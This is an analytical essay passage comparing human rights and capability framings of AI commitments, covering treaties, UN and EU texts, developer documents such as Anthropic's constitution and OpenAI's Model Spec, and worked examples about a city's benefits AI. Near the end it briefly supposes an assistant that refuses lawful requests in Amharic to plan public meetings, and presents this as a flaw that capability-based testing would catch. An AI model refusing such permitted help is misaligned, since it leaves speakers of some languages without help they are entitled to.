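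Treaties seem to work in a similar way. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons compared what governments did before and after they ratified several human rights treaties. Governments that already intend to behave well may be more likely to ratify, so she used statistical methods to separate the effect of a treaty from those intentions. She found the clearest improvements in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships. Ratifying the convention against torture, for instance, was followed by less torture mainly in these countries. Simmons argues that this is because people there have both a reason to use a treaty and some chance of succeeding. Citizens of a stable democracy usually have other protections, while people under a dictatorship may go to prison for trying to use one.

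These two studies suggest that putting a right into law achieves most where people can organise around it. Neither study compares rights with capabilities, but the same is presumably true of capabilities.

### Sen on recognition and agitation

Sen thinks that critics who ask only whether a claim is enforceable have too narrow a view of what human rights are for. The English legal philosopher Herbert Hart described moral rights as the parents of law, because people appeal to them when they call for legislation. Sen agrees, but his 2004 article adds two other ways human rights have an effect. One is recognition, as when governments adopted the Universal Declaration without making it binding. The other is agitation, as when organisations such as Amnesty International investigate abuses, publicise them and put pressure on those responsible.

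Campaigners can use the language of either capabilities or human rights to put pressure on governments outside the courts. When a human development report shows that girls in one province are far less likely than boys to finish school, for example, campaigners can use it to embarrass a minister, even though no court would hear the case. Judging a vocabulary only by whether courts can enforce it would ignore the effect of such reports.

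But Sen's reply is more helpful to campaigners than to someone about to lose her home. Publicity might persuade the next government to build more houses, but the families at New Rust needed somebody with the power to stop an eviction that week. People often need agitation and law together. South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign spent years demanding nevirapine, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby, and in 2002 it won a Constitutional Court order that public hospitals provide it. For a time the government did not fully comply, and the group partly blamed itself, because it had turned to other issues.

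## How current commitments on AI are worded

Governments and AI companies have made many written commitments about AI since 2021, but very few can be enforced in court. European governments have mostly worded theirs in terms of human rights. India and China have led texts mostly about development and access to technology. Only the United Nations Development Programme has applied Sen's capability approach to AI at any length, in a report that no government had to sign.

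### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for its human rights court. On 5 September 2024, in Vilnius, it opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Most of the convention's obligations begin with "Each Party shall", so the duties fall on states (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 4 requires each state to ensure that the development and use of AI systems are consistent with its existing obligations to protect human rights. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes the convention as a common framework for applying obligations that each state already has, and the convention creates no new human rights.

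Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets a disability benefit, and the system turns down a woman who can hardly walk. Article 14 of the convention would require her state to ensure she could get enough information to contest the decision and could complain to a competent authority. Article 26 would require the state to have an independent body check its compliance with the convention. But the convention gives her no international court or committee to appeal to. It sets up only a conference of the states that join, and each state reports to it within two years of joining and periodically after that.

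A state must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen to take other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

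Some of the provisions tie a duty of the state to what people can actually do, which is the central concern of the capability approach. Article 5 refers to people's "ability to freely form opinions", which takes more than an absence of censorship, and Article 18 requires states to take account of the specific needs of children and people with disabilities.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists 21 signatories. The most recent is Albania, which signed on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the European Union has ratified the convention, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). Since the Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three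 of them from members. Because of a waiting period of about three months, it could not enter into force before February 2027 even if all four arrived in October 2026, and the woman who lost her benefit cannot rely on it in any country until it does.

### Impact assessments in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that binds its 27 member states, is more specific about who must do what. Under Article 27, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. The same duty applies to companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must all describe who is likely to be affected, what harm the system could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then report the results to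 a national supervisory authority.

If the city were in the European Union, its officials would have to consider disabled applicants before switching the system on. This requirement, like the British duty to consider equality when making decisions, makes officials look for a problem but does not guarantee the woman her benefit. She could complain to the supervisory authority if she thought someone had broken the Act, and could ask the city to explain the AI system's part in the decision.

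The assessments were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The earlier one covers uses such as welfare and credit, so the city has until December 2027.

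The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that proposes adding "algorithmic transparency" to the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Parliament cannot change the Charter on its own, so this remains a proposal for now.

### Rights wording that most governments accepted

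In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, including China but not the United States, which was not then a member, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its first value is respect for human rights and human dignity, and governments agreed that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. Another value is living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies, which the drafters explained by saying that every person belongs to a greater whole. This resembles Hoffmann and Metz's account of ubuntu, and the drafters evidently saw no need to drop human rights in order to include it. The recommendation is not binding, but states promise to report on what they have done about it.

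The United Nations General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which passed without a vote in March. The research organisation IISD reports that more than 120 member states backed it. Its wording on rights is surprisingly firm, calling on states and others to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. The draft submitted to the Assembly named 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya, Morocco, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, so the text had support beyond the West.

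The UN General Assembly also adopted the resolution China introduced, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), without a vote on 1 July. Its opening lines recall the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but it mainly addresses the gap between rich and poor countries. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that the resolution had over 140 sponsors and that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American resolution "more general" than his own.

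Adoption without a vote does not show that every government supported the resolutions. A government that disliked either one could let it pass, knowing it would not be legally bound. But no government disliked the human rights wording enough to insist on voting against it.

### New Delhi and Shanghai

The declaration adopted at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 does not contain the word "rights". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States and China, and called the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

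The governments say they will cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". They mostly recognise or take note of things, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a playbook on training workers. They use the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages.

The declaration begins with a phrase it translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and it later quotes the Sanskrit saying that the world is one family. These phrases are vernacularization at the diplomatic level, but unlike the activists' versions in Baroda, they don't express an entitlement, because the declaration contains none. The closest it comes to Sen is a sentence about AI "enabling individuals to access knowledge", services and opportunities, which describes what AI might do without promising it.

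China's government had published its own proposal, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), at a conference in Shanghai the previous summer. The plan has thirteen points and never mentions human rights. The word "rights" appears once for intellectual property and once in a phrase about the "digital and intelligent rights and interests of women and children". "Rights and interests" is the usual English for *quanyi*, a common term in Chinese law that shares its first character with *quanli* ("rights"). The plan also calls for protecting personal privacy and eliminating discrimination, so it includes some of what human rights protect, under other names. It doesn't identify who owes these protections, because most of its points begin with "We need to" or "We support" and it has no list of governments to show who "we" are.

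China's National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a more practical follow-up plan on 17 July 2026. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes the plan's measures in eight areas, including better data, access to computing power and open-source development.

### The Human Development Report

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) devoted its annual *Human Development Report 2025*, published that May, to AI. According to the summary, the aim of development is for people "to live lives they value and have reason to value", which is Sen's formula. UNDP also objects that headlines about what AI can do obscure the choices that people have and can realise.

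IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI's Potential to Reignite Development* (2025) lists the report's recommendations that governments and others should build an economy in which people work with AI instead of competing against it, give people a say in AI from design to deployment, and invest in "capabilities that count" by modernising schools and health systems. This is sensible advice about where to spend money, but a pupil whose school gets neither teachers nor computers could not use it to show that anyone had failed her, for the reasons O'Neill gave about hunger.

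### What developers tell their models

AI companies write another kind of document, which sets out how their systems should behave. In 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a list of principles that it called a constitution. During training, a model used one of these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers. A model then used a principle to compare pairs of answers, and further training favoured the answers it chose.

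Anthropic took several of the principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One asked for the response that most supports freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. Others came from sources such as Apple's terms of service, and some asked for the response least likely to offend people outside the West. Anthropic said it chose the declaration because people from different legal and cultural backgrounds had drafted it and all 193 members of the United Nations had ratified it at least in part. This is overstated, since states do not ratify declarations and most of today's members had no part in the drafting. Anthropic also turned an article about how human beings should treat one another into a test for choosing between two responses, without giving users any right they could claim.

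In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long essay that gives reasons for the behaviour it wants. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh many values, including privacy, equal treatment and protection of vulnerable people, and strongly emphasises people's agency. Claude should respect choices it would not make itself and help people with their own projects, because people who can do more of what they set out to do are better able to direct their lives. This reasoning is close to Sen's, although "capabilities" in the essay normally refers to what the model can do. Anthropic also describes some protections for users that businesses building on Claude cannot remove. For instance, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere.

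OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses more explicit rights language in its equivalent document, the Model Spec. In 2025 it added a statement to the document that "human safety and human rights are paramount" to its mission, followed by a few limits it commits to uphold, such as not allowing its models to facilitate persecution or mass surveillance. Much of the rest of the document covers whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict, and how to leave users free to explore ideas and make their own decisions.

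The two companies' commitments differ less than their wording suggests. Each company made its promises on its own authority and can revise them without asking anyone. A user in Lagos who thinks a model has treated her unfairly can complain to the company, but neither document provides an independent body to hear her complaint.

| Document | Key words | Duty-bearer | Remedy | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
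| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Human rights, dignity, interconnected societies | Mainly states | Recommends that states provide redress | 193 member states |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, development | States and others | None | Over 120 backers, no vote |
| UN resolution, July 2024 | Capacity-building, digital divides | States | None | Over 140 sponsors, no vote |
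| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | States that ratify | Complaint to a national authority, once in force | 21 signatories, one ratification |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Fundamental rights | Public bodies and some companies | Complaint to a supervisory authority | The EU, binding on 27 states |
| Human Development Report, 2025 | Choices, freedoms, capabilities | Nobody in particular | None | No government signature needed |
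| China's action plan, 2025 | Sovereignty, development, capacity-building | An unspecified "we" | None | No list of states |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Welfare, access, sovereignty | Nobody, since all of it is voluntary | None | 90 countries and two organisations |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2023 | Freedom, equality, harmlessness | Anthropic, through its model | None | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Safety, honesty, people's agency | Anthropic, through its model | None | Anthropic |
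| OpenAI's Model Spec | Human safety, human rights, user freedom | OpenAI, partly through its models | None | OpenAI |

### Whether rights wording costs endorsements

UNESCO's recommendation refers to human rights throughout and has more endorsers than either the New Delhi declaration or the Council of Europe's convention. The declaration, which does not use the word "rights", has 92 endorsers, while the convention has human rights in its title and 21 signatories. Comparing only those two would give the misleading impression that talk of rights puts governments off.

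A better explanation of the difference is how much each text requires of a government. Ratifying the convention would oblige a state to provide complaints procedures and independent oversight and to report on what it had done, whereas endorsing the New Delhi declaration creates no obligations. Thirteen of the convention's 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, also endorsed the declaration, so they were evidently willing to endorse either wording. Nearly all the signatories have so far put off ratification, which would make the convention binding on them.

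The rules on who may sign the convention also limit the number of signatories. Only members of the Council of Europe, the European Union and other states that helped to draft the convention may sign it now. Other states can join only after it is in force and only by invitation, which requires the consent of every state that has joined. The twelve African governments that endorsed the New Delhi declaration did not help to draft the convention, so they could not have signed it, regardless of their views on human rights.

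The two General Assembly resolutions make a fairer comparison, because the same body adopted both in the same year and neither is binding. The Chinese text had perhaps 20 more sponsors. That might reflect a preference for its wording, but poorer countries also had a good reason to sponsor it regardless of wording, because it offered them the prospect of training and equipment.

Timing could also matter. Governments accepted the most explicit rights wording between 2021 and 2024, and the declaration without it came in 2026. One summit is not enough to tell whether governments have become less willing to mention human rights in connection with AI or the Indian hosts wanted a text that both the United States and China would endorse.

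When governments left rights out, they wrote about sovereignty, infrastructure and economic growth rather than capabilities in Nussbaum's sense. None of those subjects commits them to asking how any particular person is doing. The only text here that builds on the capability approach is the Human Development Report, which governments did not have to accept or reject. A good test of Nussbaum's claim would be a binding treaty on what people must be able to do when AI systems make decisions about them, but no government has proposed one.

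### "Capabilities" and "capacity-building"

In the AI industry, "capabilities" usually means what an AI system can do, such as write software or pass a medical examination, rather than what people can do. When the governments at New Delhi called for more "public awareness of AI capabilities", they wanted people to know what the systems can do.

The two kinds of capability can move in opposite directions. Suppose the city replaces its benefits office with a much better AI system that answers questions accurately in forty languages, but only online. Model capability has gone up. The woman who can hardly walk is better off if she has a computer, since she no longer has to travel. Her neighbour, who cannot read and used to get help from a clerk, can no longer apply. An official could correctly describe the software as having "expanded capabilities" even though the neighbour can now do less than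 before.

"Capacity-building" causes a different confusion, because in United Nations documents it means helping countries acquire skills, institutions and equipment. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) describes the Chinese resolution as aiming to increase the "technology capabilities" of developing countries. China's action plan lists joint laboratories, training programmes and shared datasets under the same heading. The country or its institutions receive these things, and its people may or may not benefit. A data centre and 200 trained engineers would add the same capacity to a ministry whether it used them to warn farmers about crop disease or to track journalists.

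Countries still have reason to build capacity, because without engineers they cannot check whether a foreign company's system discriminates against their citizens. The demand for capacity also continues the complaint about representation that Asian governments made at Bangkok in 1993. But a state's share of the world's computing power is a question about fairness between states, and an official can settle it fully without knowing whether the neighbour can apply for her benefit.

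Translation into Chinese makes the confusion worse, because the same noun, *nengli*, appears in the terms for a model's capability (*moxing nengli*) and capacity-building (*nengli jianshe*), and in the usual term for Sen's concept of capability (*kexing nengli*). A Chinese and a British delegate could agree on a sentence about "strengthening capabilities for all" while one expects a data centre and the other expects that people like the neighbour will be able to apply.

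## One AI commitment written in both vocabularies

Scholars have defended both human rights and capabilities as a basis for promises about AI. Their arguments are easier to judge when applied to a specific promise, such as one a city might make to disabled people when an AI system decides their benefit claims. Delegates who agreed on a general phrase like "strengthening capabilities for all" would discover that they had misunderstood each other as soon as someone asked who must be able to do what, and who must ensure it.

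### Rights as the baseline

Most research on making AI systems fair comes from the West. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) worry that researchers build in Western values without noticing. Much of the early work developed around American law, so researchers focus on discrimination by race and gender and give very little attention to discrimination by religion or language. The Universal Declaration covers all four, so a developer who worked from it would also check whether a content filter deletes more posts in one dialect than in another.

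Prabhakaran and colleagues propose human rights as a starting point because people with different moral beliefs already accept them, and because states, companies and individuals all have duties under them. Campaign groups also use the language of human rights, but researchers rarely do. Among 138 papers and abstracts from a leading conference on AI fairness in 2019 and 2020, Prabhakaran and colleagues found only one research paper and two tutorials that engaged with human rights scholarship. They call respect for human rights "necessary but not sufficient", and don't claim that rights cover all of AI ethics. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, had already objected to replacing ethics with the Universal Declaration.

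They also think AI could enlarge some rights. The covenant on economic and social rights promises everyone the "highest attainable standard" of health, which may be low in a country with few doctors. If software can cheaply detect eye disease in people with diabetes, as it already does in India, a higher standard becomes attainable, and patients might gain a right to the software. The idea is attractive but leaves open whether the patient's government, a foreign donor or the developer has to pay.

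Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, avoid that question by limiting what they require of AI. They would bind every civilian AI system to negative rights, which forbid interference with a person's life, body, property or freedom. Positive rights, such as those to health care or a pension, would remain the state's responsibility. An action would comply with negative rights if a court or similar body would judge that it does. An advanced system would learn to predict these judgments and drop any plan that carried too much risk.

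Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest how large the penalty for violating a right should be. Suppose the most a system can gain from its task is R, and it should never accept a risk of p or more of violating that right. The penalty is then R/p. If p is 1 in 10,000, the penalty is 10,000R, and a plan with that risk has an expected penalty of 10,000R ÷ 10,000 = R. This cancels the largest possible gain, so no plan that risky is worth carrying out.

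A disability benefit is a positive right, so on this view the city, not the AI system, owes it. But Bajgar and Horenovsky note that many positive rights have a negative side. The state must provide health care, for instance, and nobody may obstruct a patient's access to it. A system that wrongly rejects a valid claim seems to obstruct access to the benefit. It is harder to say whether a system that sends a man a correct letter he can't read obstructs his access or merely fails to help him.

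### Culture as an excuse

In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong describes two ways people can use culture to excuse violations of important values. They can claim that the local culture lacks a value such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting one, such as the view that state intervention is good. Wong argues that supporters of a human rights approach to governing AI had neglected culture, which leaves the approach philosophically incomplete and perhaps hard to apply outside the West, but he does not conclude that it is useless.

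Prabhakaran and colleagues answer this sort of criticism by arguing that human rights are a minimal response to threats people face everywhere, and that anti-colonial movements have used them against Western powers. This is a good reply to someone who calls rights foreign, but it is less useful when two countries both accept a right to privacy and interpret it differently.

Coeckelbergh (2025) largely agrees with Wong and mentions Nussbaum's capabilities as one way to combine a shared minimum with local variation. But an official could use either excuse against capabilities just as easily, for example by saying that people in his country don't care about "control over one's environment". Coeckelbergh also points out that the United States and the European Union talk about human rights while competing with China, and new wording would not remove any distrust this causes.

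Human rights documents and Nussbaum's capabilities theory both appeal to dignity. The philosopher Jon Rueda and his colleagues argue in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* that the term has Western and Christian roots and cultures interpret it differently. According to Coeckelbergh, people have appealed to dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

Another response to Wong is to include culture among the things rights protect. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan et al., 2025) covers two relevant kinds of right. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights already includes a right to take part in cultural life. A community whose language no AI system handles well could appeal to that right without arguing that human rights are foreign to it.

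### Capabilities as a test of design

*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) proposes that developers ask how an AI tool affects the capabilities on Nussbaum's list. The main question is which conversion factors the designers assume people have. Its example is a well-known American algorithm that estimated how ill patients were from how much had been spent on their health care. The algorithm judged Black patients healthier than equally sick White patients. Spending is a reasonable sign of illness only among people who can get to a doctor and pay for one.

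Ratti and Graves also imagine a company that uses AI to choose which people with diabetes should receive healthy meals at home. If the designers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, the meals will be of little use to a homeless person. If they discard badly scanned medical records because cleaning them up takes too much work, they may exclude patients from the poorest districts. They propose an internal audit to find such assumptions. The developers document how they built the tool, and software marks the passages that bear on conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists then assess those passages and discuss changes with the developers.

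This is more practical advice than most lists of AI principles contain. But Ratti and Graves intend it for matters that the law leaves open, and the auditors work inside the company. If the auditors find that the meals never reach homeless patients and the company does nothing, the audit gives those patients no way to complain.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build claims into capabilities from the start. In their mathematical account, a person has resources x and personal characteristics c, and lives under social conditions s. Each way of using her resources, f, gives her a bundle of functionings, b = f(x; s, c). All the bundles she could reach make up her freedom, Q. A smaller set, Q\*, contains only those that keep her above a minimum on every basic capability, and everyone is entitled to have at least one bundle in it. An AI system may affect her only if it meets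 two conditions:

1. If she had a bundle in Q\* before, she still has one afterwards.
2. For each of the best lives open to her, by her own considered values, a life at least as good by those values is still open.

Suppose the city's system wrongly stops a woman's benefit payments. If she can no longer afford to eat, the system has broken the first condition. If she can still eat but can't pay for the taxi to the choir that is central to her life, it has broken only the second. London and Heidari also distinguish meaningful benefits from trivial ones. A voice-controlled music speaker lets its owner do something new, but for most people it does little for their basic capabilities or the plans they care about.

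The conditions work less well when the question is what someone was owed. If a clerical error has been doubling a man's benefit and he has built his life around the money, correcting it leaves him with no life as good as the one he had, and so breaks the second condition as they state it. They could reply that the extra money was never his. That seems right, but it is a judgement about claims, and nobody can derive it from a description of what he is able to do.

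The first condition has the opposite problem, because it protects only people who start above the minimum. London and Heidari add a duty not to worsen access to basic capabilities for anyone already below it. If the system wrongly rejects a woman's first application, she may be no worse off than before, even though the city has failed to pay what it owes her.

### Two drafts for the benefits office

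In the vocabulary of rights, the city's promise might read: "Everyone who applies for a disability benefit has a right to the reasons for the decision and to a review by an official who can change it. The city owes both to each applicant, who may go to the benefits tribunal if she does not get them."

In the vocabulary of capabilities, the commitment might read: "Everyone who applies for a disability benefit should really be able to understand the decision and have any mistake corrected, whatever her health, schooling, language or equipment."

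| | Rights draft | Capability draft |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-bearer | The city | Not specified |
| Breach | The city gives no reasons or no review | An applicant cannot understand the decision or get a mistake corrected |
| Complainant | The applicant | Not specified |
| Measure | Share of decisions with reasons, and of reviews done on time | Share of applicants who could get a mistake corrected if they tried |
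| Likely cultural objection | It turns a request for help into a quarrel with officials | It expects each person to do what her family would do for her |

A drafter could add the city and the tribunal to the capability draft, which would give applicants a right to a capability. The two drafts would still differ on what counts as a breach. The city can comply with the rights draft by sending letters and holding reviews, but under the capability draft it would also have to find out whether these helped the applicants.

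The two drafts also draw different cultural objections. Someone who thinks like Rosemont might dislike the rights draft because it prepares applicants for a dispute with the city before anyone has treated them badly. He might prefer the capability draft, but could still ask why a disabled woman should be expected to handle an appeal when her brother deals with all the family's papers. The drafter could reasonably count her as able to appeal if her brother will do it when she asks, and if she could turn to somebody else should he want the money for himself.

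An official might also say that people in his country don't expect the government to explain itself. This is Wong's first kind of excuse, and it is fairly easy to check, because the city can ask the people it has turned down whether they want to know why.

### A hundred applicants and an appeal portal

The numbers in this example are invented. In one year the AI system rejects 100 disabled applicants. The city sends each of them the reasons and a link to an online portal for appeals. All 100 have the right to appeal, but only 20 can use the portal. Of the other 80, 45 have no computer or internet connection, 25 cannot read well enough to fill in the form, and 10 cannot use a screen or a telephone without someone beside them.

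Under the rights draft, the city can report complete success because it gave reasons to everybody and reviewed every appeal it received. But while all 100 people it rejected have a formal right to appeal, 80 of them lack the capability because they can't use the portal. If 30 of the rejections were mistaken and the mistakes were spread evenly, the 20 people who can use the portal will get 6 mistakes corrected, and the other 24 will stand.

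A good lawyer would dispute the city's report. She could cite Goldberg v. Kelly to argue that a portal is no more use to these applicants than written objections were to many of New York's welfare recipients. But she would need a client, and people who can't use a portal are probably among the least likely to find a lawyer. A survey could find them even if none of them sued.

The city could also use the survey to choose remedies. A telephone line would help the 45 people without a connection and the 25 who have trouble reading, raising the number who could appeal to 90. The other 10 would need home visits. Ratti and Graves want auditors to collect this kind of information, but the capability draft does not oblige the city to pay for either remedy.

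The city might prefer to review every rejection automatically, so that nobody had to appeal. This would correct more mistakes, but an applicant who dreads another medical examination might not want her case reopened. London and Heidari accept acting on a competent adult's behalf without her agreement only in rare cases. One condition is that it is impossible to tell her what she needs to know and let her decide, but the city can usually ask an applicant whether she wants a review.

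### More benefits and no reasons

In a changed version of the example, again with invented numbers, 100 disabled people apply and 80 of them qualify. Before the city bought the AI system, its officials paid 60 of the 80 and gave all 100 applicants reasons. The new system pays 75 of the 80 and gives no reasons. Fifteen more people can now pay for a carer or a taxi, so opportunity has risen. But the city has violated the process freedom of all 100, because it no longer explains important decisions about their lives.

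A capability theorist could object that being able to understand and challenge a decision is also a capability, and that the new system has taken it away. This is a good point about the 5 people the system wrongly rejects, who would get their money if they could show the mistake. But no explanation would get the benefit for the 20 who don't qualify. Although they are in much the same position as Sen's prisoner, whom a proper trial would have sent to the same cell, the city still owes them an explanation.

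Someone who used only the two conditions in *Beneficent Intelligence* would approve the new system and miss what is wrong with it. Compared with the old system, it greatly benefits 15 people, and the 20 who don't qualify need not lose any life they valued. London and Heidari present the conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and they recognise fair process as a separate part of fairness.

### An assistant with no court behind it

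Unlike the benefits office, which answers to a city and a tribunal, a general AI assistant may have users in a hundred countries and no court with authority over the rules its developer has written. Suppose an official at an interior ministry uploads thousands of messages from a factory town and asks the assistant to list the people most likely to organise a march, so that the police can stop them from hiring a hall.

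The developer might have written a rule about rights, under which the assistant must not help anyone prevent people from meeting peacefully or forming associations, or a rule about capabilities, under which it should leave people at least as able to organise as they were before. The assistant should refuse under the rights rule, but under the capability rule it must first predict what refusing would change. If the ministry can get the same list from another program by the afternoon, refusing would not change what the townspeople can do. The rights rule is better here because it concerns what the assistant takes part in.

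The rights rule still needs more detail, because governments have good reasons to restrict some marches. Most people would accept an official's request to move the route away from a hospital entrance, for example. Chatham House (2023) recommends human rights as the baseline for governing AI partly because human rights law has tests of necessity and proportionality, which are used to judge whether a restriction is needed and whether it goes too far. Moving the route would probably pass, while a list of likely organisers who have broken no law would not. A court applies these tests after hearing both sides, but the assistant has only the official's word that the march will be violent.

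The assistant could try to predict what a court would decide, as Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest. If the court were one of the country's own and the government controlled it, the prediction would favour the ministry. Bajgar and Horenovsky have an international convention in mind, and are optimistic that governments could agree on one, since even authoritarian governments don't want dangerous AI systems violating rights on their own initiative. But this assistant would be violating rights at a government's request, and that government is unlikely to sign a convention against it. They also say that a system should ask humans or hold back when a statute seems to conflict with a right, but that advice is safe only if the human is someone other than the official.

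The ministry might defend its request by saying that the country values stability, which is Wong's second kind of excuse. But the people planning the march belong to the country too, and they evidently disagree. The ministry has a better point if it asks why a foreign company should decide what its officials can do. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that regional perspectives should inform global rules for AI, since people in the global South are at a disadvantage in the forums where those rules are written. Rewriting the rule in terms of capabilities would not answer this objection, because the same company would still have written it.

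The capability rule is more useful for checking the assistant's ordinary behaviour. The developer could ask the assistant, in thirty languages, to help plan a lawful public meeting. If it helps well in English but refuses in Amharic because it mistakes the request for incitement, Amharic speakers get less help with organising than English speakers do. That refusal would not break a rule against helping to suppress meetings, so a check based on that rule would miss it.

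### Rights for limits, capabilities for results

Because the two drafts miss different things, it makes sense to combine them. There is some precedent for this. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, describes a 2019 United Nations roadmap on AI that covers four layers of capacity in a country, namely infrastructure, data, human capabilities, and laws and policies based on human rights. For the benefits office, a mixed commitment could have four clauses:

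1. The city gives every applicant reasons and a review by an official, and treats nobody worse because of her sex, religion, language or type of disability.
2. An applicant who does not get this can go to the tribunal, which can order the city to provide it.
3. Every six months the city measures how many applicants could get a mistake corrected, and publishes the result with the main obstacles.
4. If the result is below 90 in 100, the city must open another way to appeal within three months, and any applicant can complain to the tribunal if it does not.

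The last clause matters most because, under it, the score of 20 in 100 would give the city a deadline. Without that clause, a low score would oblige nobody to act, as in Britain's monitoring framework. The threshold of 90 is arbitrary, and the city's voters or councillors would have to choose it.

Counting appeals would be a misleading way to measure people's capability to appeal, because many who could appeal don't want to. The city could instead ask volunteers to find and correct a deliberate mistake in a practice case. It would also want to know about their health, reading ability and home equipment, but their right to privacy limits how much of this it may collect and keep. Collecting information about people is more dangerous with the assistant, because a developer that studied which users were able to organise politically would be compiling the ministry's list. The developer should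 test the assistant with made-up requests instead of studying its users.

### When the two conflict

Under the mixed design, a gain in capabilities does not excuse the breach of a right. The city therefore can't defend the unexplained decisions by pointing to the 15 extra people it pays. But if the tribunal ordered the city to switch the system off, those 15 would lose their benefits, which would do little to vindicate anyone's rights. The tribunal should let the payments continue and order the city to have officials write the missing explanations by a deadline.

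If the city says it can't afford this, the tribunal can ask whether a cheaper explanation would do and how long a delay is necessary. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that the law allows restrictions on most human rights, with rare exceptions such as the right not to be tortured. The commitment should likewise state in advance which of its rights can be restricted. It seems reasonable to let the city give explanations late, but not to let it treat one religious group worse in order to pay more people overall.

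The portal produces a harder conflict. Suppose the city has 70 hours of staff time, and helping someone takes one hour by telephone or seven by home visit. It can help all 70 people who need only a call, or the 10 who need a visit. With the calls, 90 people would be able to appeal; with the visits, 30 would. By the measure alone, the city should make the calls. That would meet the fourth clause, and the city could stop there, even though the 10 people who need visits have the same right to a review as everyone else.

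The city can fairly start with the telephone calls, because they help more people sooner, provided that, for each of the 10 people still waiting, it suspends the deadline for appeals until somebody visits. If it never sends anyone, each of the 10 can complain under the second clause, even though the published score looks good.

If rights come first, it also matters which claims count as rights. The company that supplied the AI system may say that explaining the system's decisions would reveal trade secrets. If the commitment ranked this claim to secrecy equally with an applicant's claim to reasons, the company could block the explanations in the name of rights. The city could avoid this by refusing to buy a system whose decisions it is not allowed to explain.

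The assistant's developer could copy the first and third clauses now, by publishing its limits and testing the results. The second and fourth require a tribunal. The developer could set up an independent panel and promise users in their contracts to follow its decisions. But the people on the ministry's list may never have used the assistant, so they would have no contract to rely on.
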